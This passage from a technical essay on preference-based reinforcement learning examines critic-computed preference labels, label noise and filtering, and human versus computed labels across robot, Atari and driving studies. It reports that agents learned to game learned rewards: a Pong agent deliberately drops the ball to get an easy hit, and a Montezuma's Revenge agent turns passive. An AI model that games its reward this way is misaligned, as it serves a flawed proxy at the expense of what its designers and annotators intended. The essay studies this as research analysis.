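for every prompt *x* and answer *y*. V(x) depends on the reward of every possible answer to the prompt, and nobody can compute that. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so subtracting one equation from the other eliminates it. DPO and Behavior Preference Regression both rely on this step.

To use a single scored answer, a method has to estimate V(x) in some other way. Direct Reward Optimization trains a second network to predict it. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, calculate it from the scored answers that the dataset already has for the prompt:

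$$\hat V(x) = \tau \log \sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\, e^{r_j/\tau}$$

They then fit the policy to the equation above by least squares.

They trained three versions of the language model Flan-T5, ranging from 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters, and asked two other language models to judge the answers. One judge preferred their method to Direct Reward Optimization in 83% to 85% of comparisons, and the other in 65% to 75%. Their method also beat Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. They didn't compare it with DPO or any other method that uses pairs, so these results don't show whether it is better to train on the scores directly.

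The formula also limits how far the method can do without pairs. If a prompt has only one answer in the dataset, the sum has one term, and

$$\hat V(x) = \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r$$

When a prompt has only one scored answer, putting this estimate into the equation for the best policy cancels the reward and leaves log π(y | x) = 0. The policy should then give that answer a probability of 1, whatever its score. The reward affects training only when the dataset has at least two scored answers to the same prompt, because their scores then determine how the probability is divided between them. Faye and colleagues present the method as a way to learn from individual scored answers. They warn that the estimate may be poor when a prompt has little variety in its answers, but with only one answer it contains no information about quality.

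A method that uses scores may still depend on comparing answers to the same prompt, as DPO does. Its advantage over hard labels is that it keeps the distances between scores, so it would treat an answer that scores 9 as nearly as good as one that scores 10.

The unknown V(x) is a weaker reason to use pairs in the control tasks. SAC's objective contains a similar quantity for each state, but it doesn't depend on the policy, so it drops out of the policy's gradient and SAC can use the critic's scores as they are. Any benefit that Dual-Feedback Actor gets from comparisons must have another source, perhaps that they ignore the size of the critic's errors.

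## What if the labels come from an inaccurate Q-function?

Ignoring the size of the critic's errors helps only if the two actions stay in the right order. If an error reverses the order, the label is wrong. In Dual-Feedback Actor, a wrong label can also affect the data that the critic learns from next, because the algorithm runs in a loop:

1. The policy acts, and the buffer stores the states, actions and rewards.
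2. The critic learns Q-values from the buffer.
3. The program uses the critic to label pairs of actions.
4. The labels make the policy favour some actions over others, which changes what goes into the buffer.

The loop corrects some of the critic's errors and preserves others. If the critic overestimates a bad action, the policy takes it, the rewards are low, and the critic's estimate falls. If the critic underestimates a good action, the policy stops taking it, so no new rewards arrive to raise the estimate. Both actions in each pair come from the buffer, so the abandoned action soon disappears from the comparisons too, and it returns only if the policy happens to sample it at random.

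Khorasani and colleagues list noise from early Q estimates among their method's main limitations. They also warn that if those estimates favour unsafe behaviour, the method may reinforce it faster than training on rewards alone. They don't test this or measure how many labels were wrong. In their theory, the policy approaches SAC's best policy as the critic approaches the true Q-values, but they don't show that the critic approaches those values when its own labels influence its data.

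### How often is a label wrong?

Suppose action *a* is truly better than action *b* by some gap, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The estimated difference is the true gap plus the difference between the two errors. Variances add, so that difference has a standard deviation of *s*√2. The label is wrong when the errors outweigh the gap:

$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-\text{gap}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

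Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With *s* = 1, 36% of labels are wrong when the gap is 0.5, 24% when it is 1, and 8% when it is 2.

A critic can have a small percentage error and still produce many wrong labels. A walker that earns 3 points per step has Q-values of about 300 at γ = 0.99. Each action lasts only 0.008 seconds, so the Q-values of two sensible actions might differ by just 1 point. An error of 1% of the Q-value, or 3 points, would make 41% of the labels wrong.

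Real pairs have gaps of many sizes. If the gaps also follow a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation *g*, the overall share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{s\sqrt{2}}{g}\right)$$

This makes 10% of the labels wrong when *s* is about a quarter of *g*, 20% when *s* is half of *g*, and 30% when the two are about equal.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the errors are not independent. One network estimates both Q-values in the same state, and any error they share cancels. For example, if the critic overestimates every action in a state by 50 points, the labels don't change. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the *s*√2 in the formula becomes *s*√(2(1 − ρ)). With a correlation of 0.99, the walker's 41% falls to 1%.

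### Overrated and unfamiliar actions

Critics tend to overestimate action values. Hado van Hasselt explained in 2010 that Q-learning does this because it updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state. If two actions are both worth 10 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 10.56. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the excess would build up to about 56 points. Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger showed in 2018 that algorithms with a separate policy network also overestimate, because the policy moves towards actions with high estimates.

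Overestimation doesn't change a label if it raises the values of both actions equally. But the critic has less data on actions that the agent has rarely tried, so its errors there are likely to be larger. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 with a typical error of 0.5, and a rare one is worth 8 with a typical error of 4. The critic then ranks the rare action first in 31% of such pairs, compared with 0.2% if both errors were 0.5. If it also overrates the rare action by 3 points on average, the share rises to 60%. Repeating a comparison doesn't help, because the same critic gives the same answer each time for a given pair.

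The second action in a Dual-Feedback Actor pair comes from a neighbouring state, so the critic may have no data on that action in the current state. Neighbouring states usually have similar Q-values, but contact with the ground can make a sharp difference. If a hopper's foot is on the floor, a torque can push it off, but if the foot is a centimetre above the floor, the same torque only swings the leg. A critic that misses this difference will overrate the torque when the foot is in the air.

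SAC also relies on the critic's estimates for untried actions. But if the critic ranks two nearly equal actions in the wrong order, SAC's update treats them almost the same, whereas a hard label favours the worse one as strongly as if it were far better.

### What wrong labels do to training

Most of the evidence on wrong labels comes from scripted teachers. When Lee and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, the algorithms they tested often performed poorly. Cheng and colleagues tried higher error rates on PEBBLE, which fits a reward model to the labels. The table gives average returns for the walker and a four-legged robot, where the maximum is 1,000, and success rates in per cent for two robot-arm tasks:

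| Task | Labels | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 100 | 93 | 22 | 18 |
| Hammering | 20,000 | 37 | 37 | 20 | 16 |

The 0% column comes from a separate set of runs. Each figure averages five runs, and the results varied a lot. On the hammering task with 10% of labels wrong, the standard deviation was 41 percentage points. Still, the four-legged robot's return fell by half with 10% of labels wrong, and the button task went from near-certain success to frequent failure as the error rate rose from 10% to 20%.

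One reason is that PEBBLE's critic learns from the reward model, so it adds up the reward model's errors over all future steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average reward error of δ can cause an average Q-value error of up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Dual-Feedback Actor avoids this because its critic learns from the task reward. Dual-Feedback Actor also always trains on new labels, whereas PEBBLE keeps training on old ones.

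If the errors are random, more labels can make up for them. When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the better option's average lead shrinks to 1 − 2ε times what it would be without errors. Reaching the same precision then takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% are flipped, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

The flipped-label tests probably overstate the harm from small, independent errors in a critic. The tests flip labels at random, so they reverse obvious pairs as often as close ones, while small critic errors mostly reverse close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm. But the tests provide little evidence about a critic that consistently overrates one kind of movement. Such a critic will produce the same mistake in thousands of labels, and adding more labels repeats it.

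### Filtering out suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, drops labels to which the reward model assigns a probability below a threshold that changes during training. On the walker, the threshold ended at 38%. RIME also reverses any label with a probability below 0.1%. To give the filter a better start, RIME first trains the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

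With 30% of the labels wrong, filtering worked much better when there were more labels:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 230 | 493 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 431 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,000 | 125 | 117 |
| Four-legged robot | 4,000 | 165 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 18 | 39 |
| Pressing a button | 20,000 | 22 | 80 |

On the hammering task with 20,000 labels, RIME succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 16% for PEBBLE. Needing more labels is less of a problem when a program supplies them, but at an error rate of 40%, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels improved RIME's return on the walker only from 498 to 555.

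Simpler remedies helped less. Label smoothing makes every hard label slightly less certain, whether the label is right or wrong, and it had almost no effect in either team's tests. Dropping a fixed share of the least likely labels raised the walker's return from 431 to 572, still well below RIME's 741.

A filter can also reinforce its own mistakes, because a reward model that picks its own training labels keeps the ones that match its current predictions. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each of which picks labels for another. On the hammering task with 40% wrong labels, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%, and the robot did better than when each model picked its own. On the button task at the same error rate, PEBBLE failed completely, filtering brought success to about 40%, and adding one expert demonstration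 brought it to about 90%. Each model kept 60% of the labels, which matches the share that were correct. A designer who doesn't know the error rate would have to guess this setting.

Huang and colleagues also used labels from a model that compares images of the robot. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of these labels were wrong. Filtering and demonstrations together raised the robot's success rate from about 20% to about 90%. On the button and hammering tasks, up to half the labels were wrong, and their method also performed poorly.

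Filters of this kind depend on wrong labels being inconsistent with the rest. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested errors linked to features of the behaviour, such as how similar two trajectories are. In most settings, an algorithm with no filtering beat the leading method for handling noisy labels. A likely reason is that a reward model can learn a consistent error as a real preference. If most labels wrongly favour high kicks, the model learns to reward them, and the filter then removes the correct labels that disagree. A critic's errors also depend on the state and the action, so this result is probably a better guide to them than tests with randomly flipped labels.

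Dual-Feedback Actor has no reward model to filter the labels. It could drop labels that are unlikely under the policy, but those are also the labels from which the policy learns something new. It needs a second estimate of the Q-values to distinguish useful corrections from mistakes.

### Making the critic's labels more accurate

Extra critics can supply that second estimate. The following figures apply the wrong-label formula to a true gap of 0.5, with *s* = 1 and independent errors in every estimate:

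| How the program labels | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 100% | 36% |
| One critic, estimated gap above 2 | 18% | 21% |
| Lower of two estimates for each action | 100% | 33% |
| Average of two critics | 100% | 31% |
| Average of five critics | 100% | 21% |
| Five critics, all in agreement | 11% | 6% |

Requiring the critics to agree discards most pairs, but a program can easily make more. Averaging and agreement both assume that the critics' errors are independent, but critics that learn from the same buffer lack the same data, so they may all overrate the same untried action. Neither method removes an error that all the critics share.

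Fujimoto and colleagues train the critic with the lower of two estimates to counter overestimation. For labelling, the table shows that averaging works slightly better when both actions are equally uncertain. The lower estimate is more useful when one action is unfamiliar. For example, if two critics value a familiar action at 10.1 and 9.9 and a rare one at 14 and 7, the average favours the rare action, while the lower estimate favours the familiar one. Favouring the familiar action is right if the rare one is worth 8. If the rare one is worth 12, the policy learns to avoid a better action and may never correct the mistake. Khorasani and colleagues mention more than one Q-network but don't say how they combine the estimates when labelling.

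Discarding pairs with small estimated gaps helps against small random errors, but a badly overrated action produces a large estimated gap and passes any threshold. Some evidence suggests that treating close pairs differently can help even when the teacher makes no errors. When Cheng and colleagues had the scripted teacher mark close pairs as ties, PEBBLE's return on the four-legged robot rose from 620 to 743, though another algorithm's fell slightly. The teacher knew the true reward, so this experiment doesn't test whether a threshold protects against a critic's errors.

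The way researchers usually choose pairs could make the problem worse. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got the best results by labelling pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. This works with a scripted teacher, which labels those pairs correctly. But a critic may be uncertain about the same pairs, so choosing them could produce its least reliable labels.

Delaying the labels gives the critic time to improve. Fujimoto and colleagues update the policy only once for every two critic updates. Dual-Feedback Actor could delay the labels longer by using SAC's ordinary update for the first 100,000 steps, which is only 1% of a 10-million-step run. This should reduce errors from an untrained critic, but it wouldn't help with actions that the agent still rarely tries.

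In a simulator, researchers could measure the labels' error rate directly. They could save 200 states from training, run enough rollouts of both actions in each pair to determine which is better, and compare the results with the critic's labels. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Researchers could also check whether the mistakes cluster around rarely tried actions. If so, more exploration would probably help more than extra critics.

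## How do computed labels compare with human labels?

Even a label computed from perfectly accurate Q-values can differ from the one a person would give. Several teams have measured the effect by training agents with the same algorithm on computed labels and on human labels, then comparing their scores. Agents trained on human labels usually scored about the same or slightly lower. A few tasks showed large differences, but these did not consistently favour either kind of label. In the game Breakout, computed labels led to higher scores in one study and human labels did in another. Most of the studies scored agents by the same task reward used to compute the labels, which gave computed labels an advantage.

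### The first tests, on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues compared computed labels with human labels in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On most tasks, the human labels came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. A program computed the other labels by comparing the summed rewards of the same kind of clips the humans saw, which were one to two seconds long.

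Each robot learned from 700 human labels, or from 350, 700 or 1,400 computed ones. On most tasks, a human label was between half as useful as a computed label and equally useful. However, Ant, a four-legged robot, did much better with human labels. The instructions told contractors to prefer an ant that was standing upright, and to compare speeds only if both ants were upright or neither was. This rule turned out to be good reward shaping, which gives credit for intermediate steps that make the real goal easier to reach. The task reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

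In most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of computed labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 computed labels, 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels take about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, so the extra 2,200 labels would cost about $16. They suggest that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at an uneven pace, which left many labels covering similar situations.

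Q\*bert and Enduro didn't fit the pattern. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the short clips were too confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent driving at random rarely manages this, so computed labels gave it little to learn from. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the real score.

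Each task had only one run with human labels, whereas the results for computed labels are averages of five runs on each robot task and three on each game. A moderate difference on a single task could therefore be luck, but the overall pattern across 15 tasks is more reliable.

### When people reward the wrong thing

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm. The agent first imitated an expert player's recorded games and then learned from up to 6,800 labels. Human labels did better than computed labels only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the other games.

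The advantage of human labels in Enduro had disappeared, probably because the algorithm had changed. With computed labels and no demonstrations, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 and the 2018 algorithm scored 1,600. People's hints about overtaking were much less valuable once the agent could discover how to overtake on its own.

Ibarz and colleagues considered four possible causes of the three failures. The reward model might not fit the labels, or the agent might not maximise the learned reward, but both problems would also affect agents trained on computed labels. The other two causes are specific to people, who might make mistakes or want something other than a high score. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the computed labels at the annotators' mistake rate of 5% to 10%, the agents did only slightly worse in most games, but much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore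 can't explain the results in Pong and Breakout.

In both of those games, the player hits a ball with a paddle, and the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to cross dangerous rooms. The annotators penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

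Like the instruction to prefer an upright ant, these were attempts at shaping. The rule for Ant stopped mattering once both ants were upright, because the faster one then won, but an agent can keep hitting a ball without limit at the expense of points. Annotators also liked clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the same useless moves instead of exploring.

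Another difference between human and computed labels did no harm in Q\*bert. The reward model trained on human labels couldn't distinguish well between short clips in which the agent covered one tile and those in which it covered two, but the model trained on computed labels could. Over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards still matched the game's score well.

### Labels from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues also tested labels that needed neither a score nor an annotator. At the start of training, the annotator compared 500 pairs of clips of the agent's play. The program then created 1,000 extra labels by pairing each of these clips with a random clip of the expert's play and labelling the expert's clip as better.

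The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which an agent rarely finds rewards by exploring. In Private Eye, training on preferences had produced a much worse agent than simple imitation, and the extra labels prevented this. They made no significant difference in most of the other games, but lowered the score in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues blame poor demonstrations. The expert averaged only 38 points and never used the game's best tactic, which is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

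A program made these labels, but the information in them came from a person. Their accuracy depends on the expert always playing better than the agent, which becomes less true as the agent improves. Ibarz and colleagues made such labels only from the agent's earliest clips.

### Why human labels can be harder to learn from

A reward model usually scores each step by its state and action alone, and it gives every step in a segment equal weight. *Preference Transformer* tested a model without these restrictions. It scores each step in light of the earlier ones and can give some steps more weight than others. The researchers labelled up to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves, and a program labelled the same pairs by summed reward. They then trained agents on fixed datasets with Implicit Q-learning. The table gives average scores over eight runs, where 100 is expert level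 for the first two groups of tasks, and the figures for the robot arm are success rates in per cent:

| Tasks | Reward model | True reward | Computed labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | simple | 59 | 26 | 20 |
| Ant in a maze | transformer | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| Walker and hopper | simple | 84 | 80 | 62 |
| Walker and hopper | transformer | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | simple | 79 | 77 | 73 |
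| Robot arm | transformer | 79 | 78 | 75 |

With the simple model, human labels did worse than computed labels on all three groups, by as much as 17 points. With the transformer, the differences were at most 4 points, and human labels did better in one case. The human labels were the same for both models, so much of their apparent disadvantage came from a reward model that couldn't represent what people were judging.

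The gap between computed and human labels varies widely by dataset. About three-quarters of the 17-point gap in the averages comes from one hopper dataset, where the score was 63 with computed labels and 12 with human labels, with a standard deviation of 30. In the larger maze, the transformer scored 42 with human labels and 23 with computed ones on one dataset, but 20 with human labels and 45 with computed ones on the other.

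*Preference Transformer* also checked how often the two kinds of label agreed, and describes the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". The examples show what the program missed:

- An ant in the maze was close to the goal but had flipped onto its back. The program preferred it to an upright ant that was farther away, and the human judge didn't.
- In another pair from the maze, the judge took into account which way the ant was heading, and the program didn't.
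- A two-legged walker was falling over. The program's choice ignored the fall.

The disagreement arose partly because the judges had been told to mark down a walker that was about to fall or was using only one leg, even if it had travelled farther. Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors to look first at how far the walker moved to the right and to use its height as a tie-breaker. Those criteria are much closer to the task reward. How often human labels match computed ones therefore depends partly on what the researchers asked people to look for.

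### A hundred crowd workers

For the largest of these comparisons, *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics as judges, instead of using researchers. The workers received a description of each task and five worked examples. The team mixed in some pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels from workers who got too many of them wrong. In a test on a driving task, each step improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from the filter, which removes workers who disagree with the experts too often.

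Yuan and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets with the true reward, computed labels and human labels. On the robots, they used three offline algorithms: Implicit Q-learning (IQL), Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3BC. They combined each algorithm with a simple reward model and with the transformer. The robot figures are averages over nine datasets, again with 100 as expert level:

| Test | True reward | Computed labels | Human labels |
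|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, game score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Q\*bert, game score | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving, success rate | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Robots, IQL, simple | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Robots, IQL, transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Robots, CQL, simple | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| Robots, CQL, transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Robots, TD3BC, simple | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Robots, TD3BC, transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

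Yuan and colleagues compared human and computed labels in five Atari games and concluded that models trained on human labels "consistently outperformed" those trained on computed ones. Models trained on human labels had the higher average score in all five games, but each average covers only three runs. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the two averages were within about 2 points of each other, well inside the variation between runs. The gap in Q\*bert is larger, but the computed-label runs had a standard deviation of 2,388 points. Only the gap in Breakout is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

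Breakout is also one of the games where Ibarz and colleagues found human labels clearly worse. This may be because their agent played the game during training and could discover tricks such as dropping the ball. Yuan and colleagues' agent learned only from recorded games, with an algorithm that discourages unfamiliar actions, so it had less opportunity to exploit flaws in the learned reward.

The very low score with computed labels may come from ties. A short clip of Breakout often contains no points, but a person can still see whether the paddle is following the ball. Christiano and colleagues noted that such ties were common in games with infrequent rewards, though they never made up a large majority of the labels.

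On the robots, the choice of algorithm and reward model mattered more than whether the labels were human or computed. With IQL, scores from human and computed labels were within a point of each other. With TD3BC, computed labels scored 23 points higher than human labels with the simple reward model and 8 points lower with the transformer. On one hopper dataset, IQL with human labels scored 87 with the simple model but only 23 with the transformer. *Preference Transformer* found that the transformer worked better than the simple model with human labels on the same type of dataset, so neither model is a reliable choice for human labels.

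Choosing the pairs more carefully can also have a large effect. In a separate test with 100 human labels, asking about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, instead of random pairs, raised a hopper's score from 43 to 63.

TD3BC's true-reward scores on the three walker datasets are identical to IQL's to two decimal places, and so are the standard deviations, which suggests a copying mistake. This doesn't affect the comparison between human and computed labels.

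### The driving test

A reward for driving is hard to design because it has to balance speed, safety and traffic rules. Yuan and colleagues tried several versions before settling on one with eight parts. A car earns points for distance travelled, for being in the correct lane and for reaching or nearly reaching its goal. It loses 40 points for a collision and smaller amounts for leaving the road, changing lanes and taking time.

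The average success rates hide different results in the three scenarios:

| Scenario | True reward | Computed labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Turning left at a junction | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Coping with cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Human labels beat the true reward only on the left turn, by 17 percentage points. That gap is well beyond the standard deviation of 3 points, though it again comes from three runs. In the example Yuan and colleagues illustrate, the car trained on the reward fails to slow down and hits the car in front, while the one trained on human labels waits and completes the turn.

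The paper describes the human-trained policy as more conservative and law-abiding. However, its average speed was only slightly lower than that of the policy trained on the reward (12.19 versus 12.42), and its ride was only slightly smoother. On the left turn, it drove a little faster. These measurements don't include a policy trained on computed labels, so they can't show whether human labels produce a different driving style than computed labels do.

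The reward may also contain an error. The printed formula gives a car that stops within 20 metres of the goal a bonus equal to its distance from the goal divided by 5. A car that stops 20 metres short would get 4 points, and one that stops 5 metres short would get 1. If the code matches the formula, a program that compares rewards would rate the car that stopped farther away higher, a mistake a person wouldn't make.

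### Spreading a few labels over many pairs

Human labels are expensive mainly because algorithms need so many of them. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with just 10 labelled pairs and have a program label thousands more by their resemblance to those pairs. A pretrained video network turns each clip into a list of numbers. An optimal transport algorithm then matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones so that the total dissimilarity between matched clips is as small as possible.

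Suppose the first clip in a labelled pair is good and the second is bad, and the algorithm matches them with two new clips, X and Y, as follows:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good clip | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bad clip | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The program compares the two ways of matching the pairs. If X corresponds to the good clip and Y to the bad one, the product of the weights is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The opposite arrangement gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, so the program labels X as better, with a score of 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. With more labelled pairs, the program adds up their differences and keeps only labels whose scores are above a threshold.

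On the standard benchmarks, a scripted teacher labels the first 10 pairs instead of a person. With so few starting labels, one pair that a person would have labelled differently can change the labels of many others. The method also blurs the distinction between computed and human labels, because a program can extend a person's judgement to thousands of pairs that the person never saw. Those extra labels match what the person wanted only if clips that the video network classes as similar would also look similar to the person in the ways that matter.

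### The score favours computed labels

In nearly all these tests, the researchers scored agents by the task reward. The computed labels came from the same reward, so an agent trained on them was learning to do exactly what the test measured. People may have wanted something slightly different, and any such difference counted as a failure.

Suppose, for example, that the walker learns to walk on two legs at 1.8 metres per second from human labels, and to hop at 2.0 from computed labels. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, with the same torques as before, the walking robot collects 2,798 points and the hopping robot 2,998. A study would report that human labels were 93% as effective as computed ones, even though both robots had learned exactly the gait they were trained to produce.

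If learning worked perfectly, agents trained on human labels could never score higher than agents trained on computed labels in a test that measures reward, because no agent can collect more reward than one that maximises it. When they do score higher, as on Ant or in Enduro, the human labels must have made the task easier to learn. That is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that the labels contain information about people's wishes that the reward lacks.

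In Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, human labels were a poor guide to what the annotators wanted, so their defeats there can't be blamed only on the test. The people who labelled clips of Pong wanted the agent to hit the ball, but presumably they didn't want it to drop the ball on purpose to get an easier hit. The agent's behaviour was bad by the game's score and probably by the annotators' own standards. The same is true of the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge, which avoids death by doing very little.

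Researchers have responded to the bias in different ways. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because people can't see torques in a video. *Preference Transformer* justifies using the task reward for scoring on the grounds that its judges were experts who knew the tasks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation still relies on predefined rewards.

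The driving test partly avoids the problem because its main measure is whether the car reached its goal. Reaching the goal is only one part of the reward, so training on the reward doesn't guarantee the highest success rate. But the success rate doesn't measure everything people care about, since a car that frightens its passengers still counts as a success if it arrives.

A more direct test would show people the trained agents and ask which they prefer. *Preference Transformer* did this for its ant mazes, with the researchers judging the agents without knowing which was which. They preferred agents trained with the transformer to agents trained with simpler reward models. But all of those agents had learned from human labels, so the test did not compare human labels with computed ones. The same procedure could compare an agent trained on human labels with one trained on computed labels.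 In 100 independent comparisons, a 65–35 split would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the result would not depend on the task reward being right.

### What people compare when they choose

When people and a scripted teacher disagree, the cause may be the reward or the way the teacher uses it. People seem to consider the agent's state at the end of a clip as well as what happens during it.

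For example, in clip C a walker sprints at 2.2 metres per second for one second and ends tipping forward, about to fall. In clip D it walks steadily at 1.8 metres per second. With the same torques as before, the walker earns 400 points in C and 350 in D, so a scripted teacher prefers C. But if the episode has 500 steps left, the steady walker can earn about 1,400 more points, while the sprinting one falls and earns almost nothing. A person who prefers D may want exactly what the reward measures, but be considering what will happen after the clip ends, which the scripted teacher ignores.

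This explanation fits all three examples from *Preference Transformer*. An ant on its back, an ant heading the wrong way and a walker about to fall have all lost future reward, which the sum of rewards over the clip doesn't include. Regret includes this loss because it measures how much the agent gives up during the clip compared with perfect play.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then asked them to compare short segments. Because the researchers knew the reward, they could calculate each segment's return and regret, and they found that regret predicted people's choices better. Assuming that people choose by regret also produced better reward functions from the same human labels. The grid was small enough to calculate perfect play exactly, and people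 had learned what everything was worth, but on a complicated robot, a person's idea of the best possible play may be wrong.

People can also change how they judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices fit a given formula without changing what they wanted. They showed people the return or regret of each segment, trained them to use one of the two, or changed the wording of the question. All three had an effect.

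Earlier instructions may have had a similar effect unintentionally. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. Contractors who followed these instructions would judge clips much as a scripted teacher does. This probably made their labels easier to fit with a model that sums rewards, and may have raised their agreement with the program. The instructions also discouraged contractors from using their knowledge of what was likely to happen next.

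A program can also take future rewards into account if it compares advantages instead of summed rewards. That should remove many of the disagreements about falls and wrong turns, as long as the critic's estimates are accurate enough. It would not remove the disagreement about the one-legged walker. If hopping is faster and the robot can keep it up, hopping earns more reward both during the clip and after it, so the program will still prefer it.

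## What if the reward is not what people want?

The program still prefers hopping because people's wishes can affect a computed label only through the reward that somebody wrote.

Suppose one designer wants a robot that covers ground by any means, and another wants one that walks like a person. If both write the walker's formula, they get the same label for every pair of clips, and nobody could work out from the labels which designer wanted what. Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let W stand for what a person wants, R for the reward they write, and Y for all the labels a program computes from it:

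$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;R)$$

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing narrows down another. The inequality holds if people's wishes affect the labels only through the reward, and not also through something else, such as an expert demonstration.

For example, a person might be equally likely to want fast walking, slow walking, fast hopping or slow hopping. Identifying which one they want takes 2 bits. A reward that depends only on speed supplies 1 bit, and a million labels computed from it supply at most that bit. One error-free human comparison of a walking clip with a hopping clip at the same speed would supply the other bit.

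Computed labels contain some information about what people want, because people write the rewards. Whoever set the walker's torque penalty at 0.001 decided that effort matters and how much speed is worth giving up to reduce it, and the labels reflect both decisions.

### Where a program judges better than a person

One objection is that a reward can reflect differences that a human judge would miss. Suppose a robot walks at the same speed in two clips, but its squared torques add up to 1 per step in the first and 5 in the second. If the reward penalizes torque, the first clip might earn 0.5 points more over 125 steps, and a program would pick it every time. A person can't see torques in a video and would have to guess. The contractors who labelled short clips of Q\*bert for Christiano and colleagues may have had a similar problem.

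In such cases, the computed label can be closer to what the person wants than the person's own label. The inequality allows this because it limits computed labels to what the reward contains but sets no minimum for human labels. But the program's advantage is that it measures what happened, and it prefers gentle movement only because a designer chose to penalise torque. Showing the person the torque next to the video would give them the same measurement, and they could still object to the gait.

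### One missing term

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that encounters lava, a terrain its designer never considered. The reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it. A reward that assigns no value to something can cause similar harm.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every metre it travels. The direct route to a door is 12 metres long and crosses a flower bed, while the path around the bed is 20 metres long. The returns are −12 and −20, so a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives the direct route a 99.97% chance of being preferred. But the owner would accept up to 30 extra metres of travel to save the flowers. Deducting 30 points for crossing the bed changes the returns to −42 and −20, so the owner prefers the path around it.

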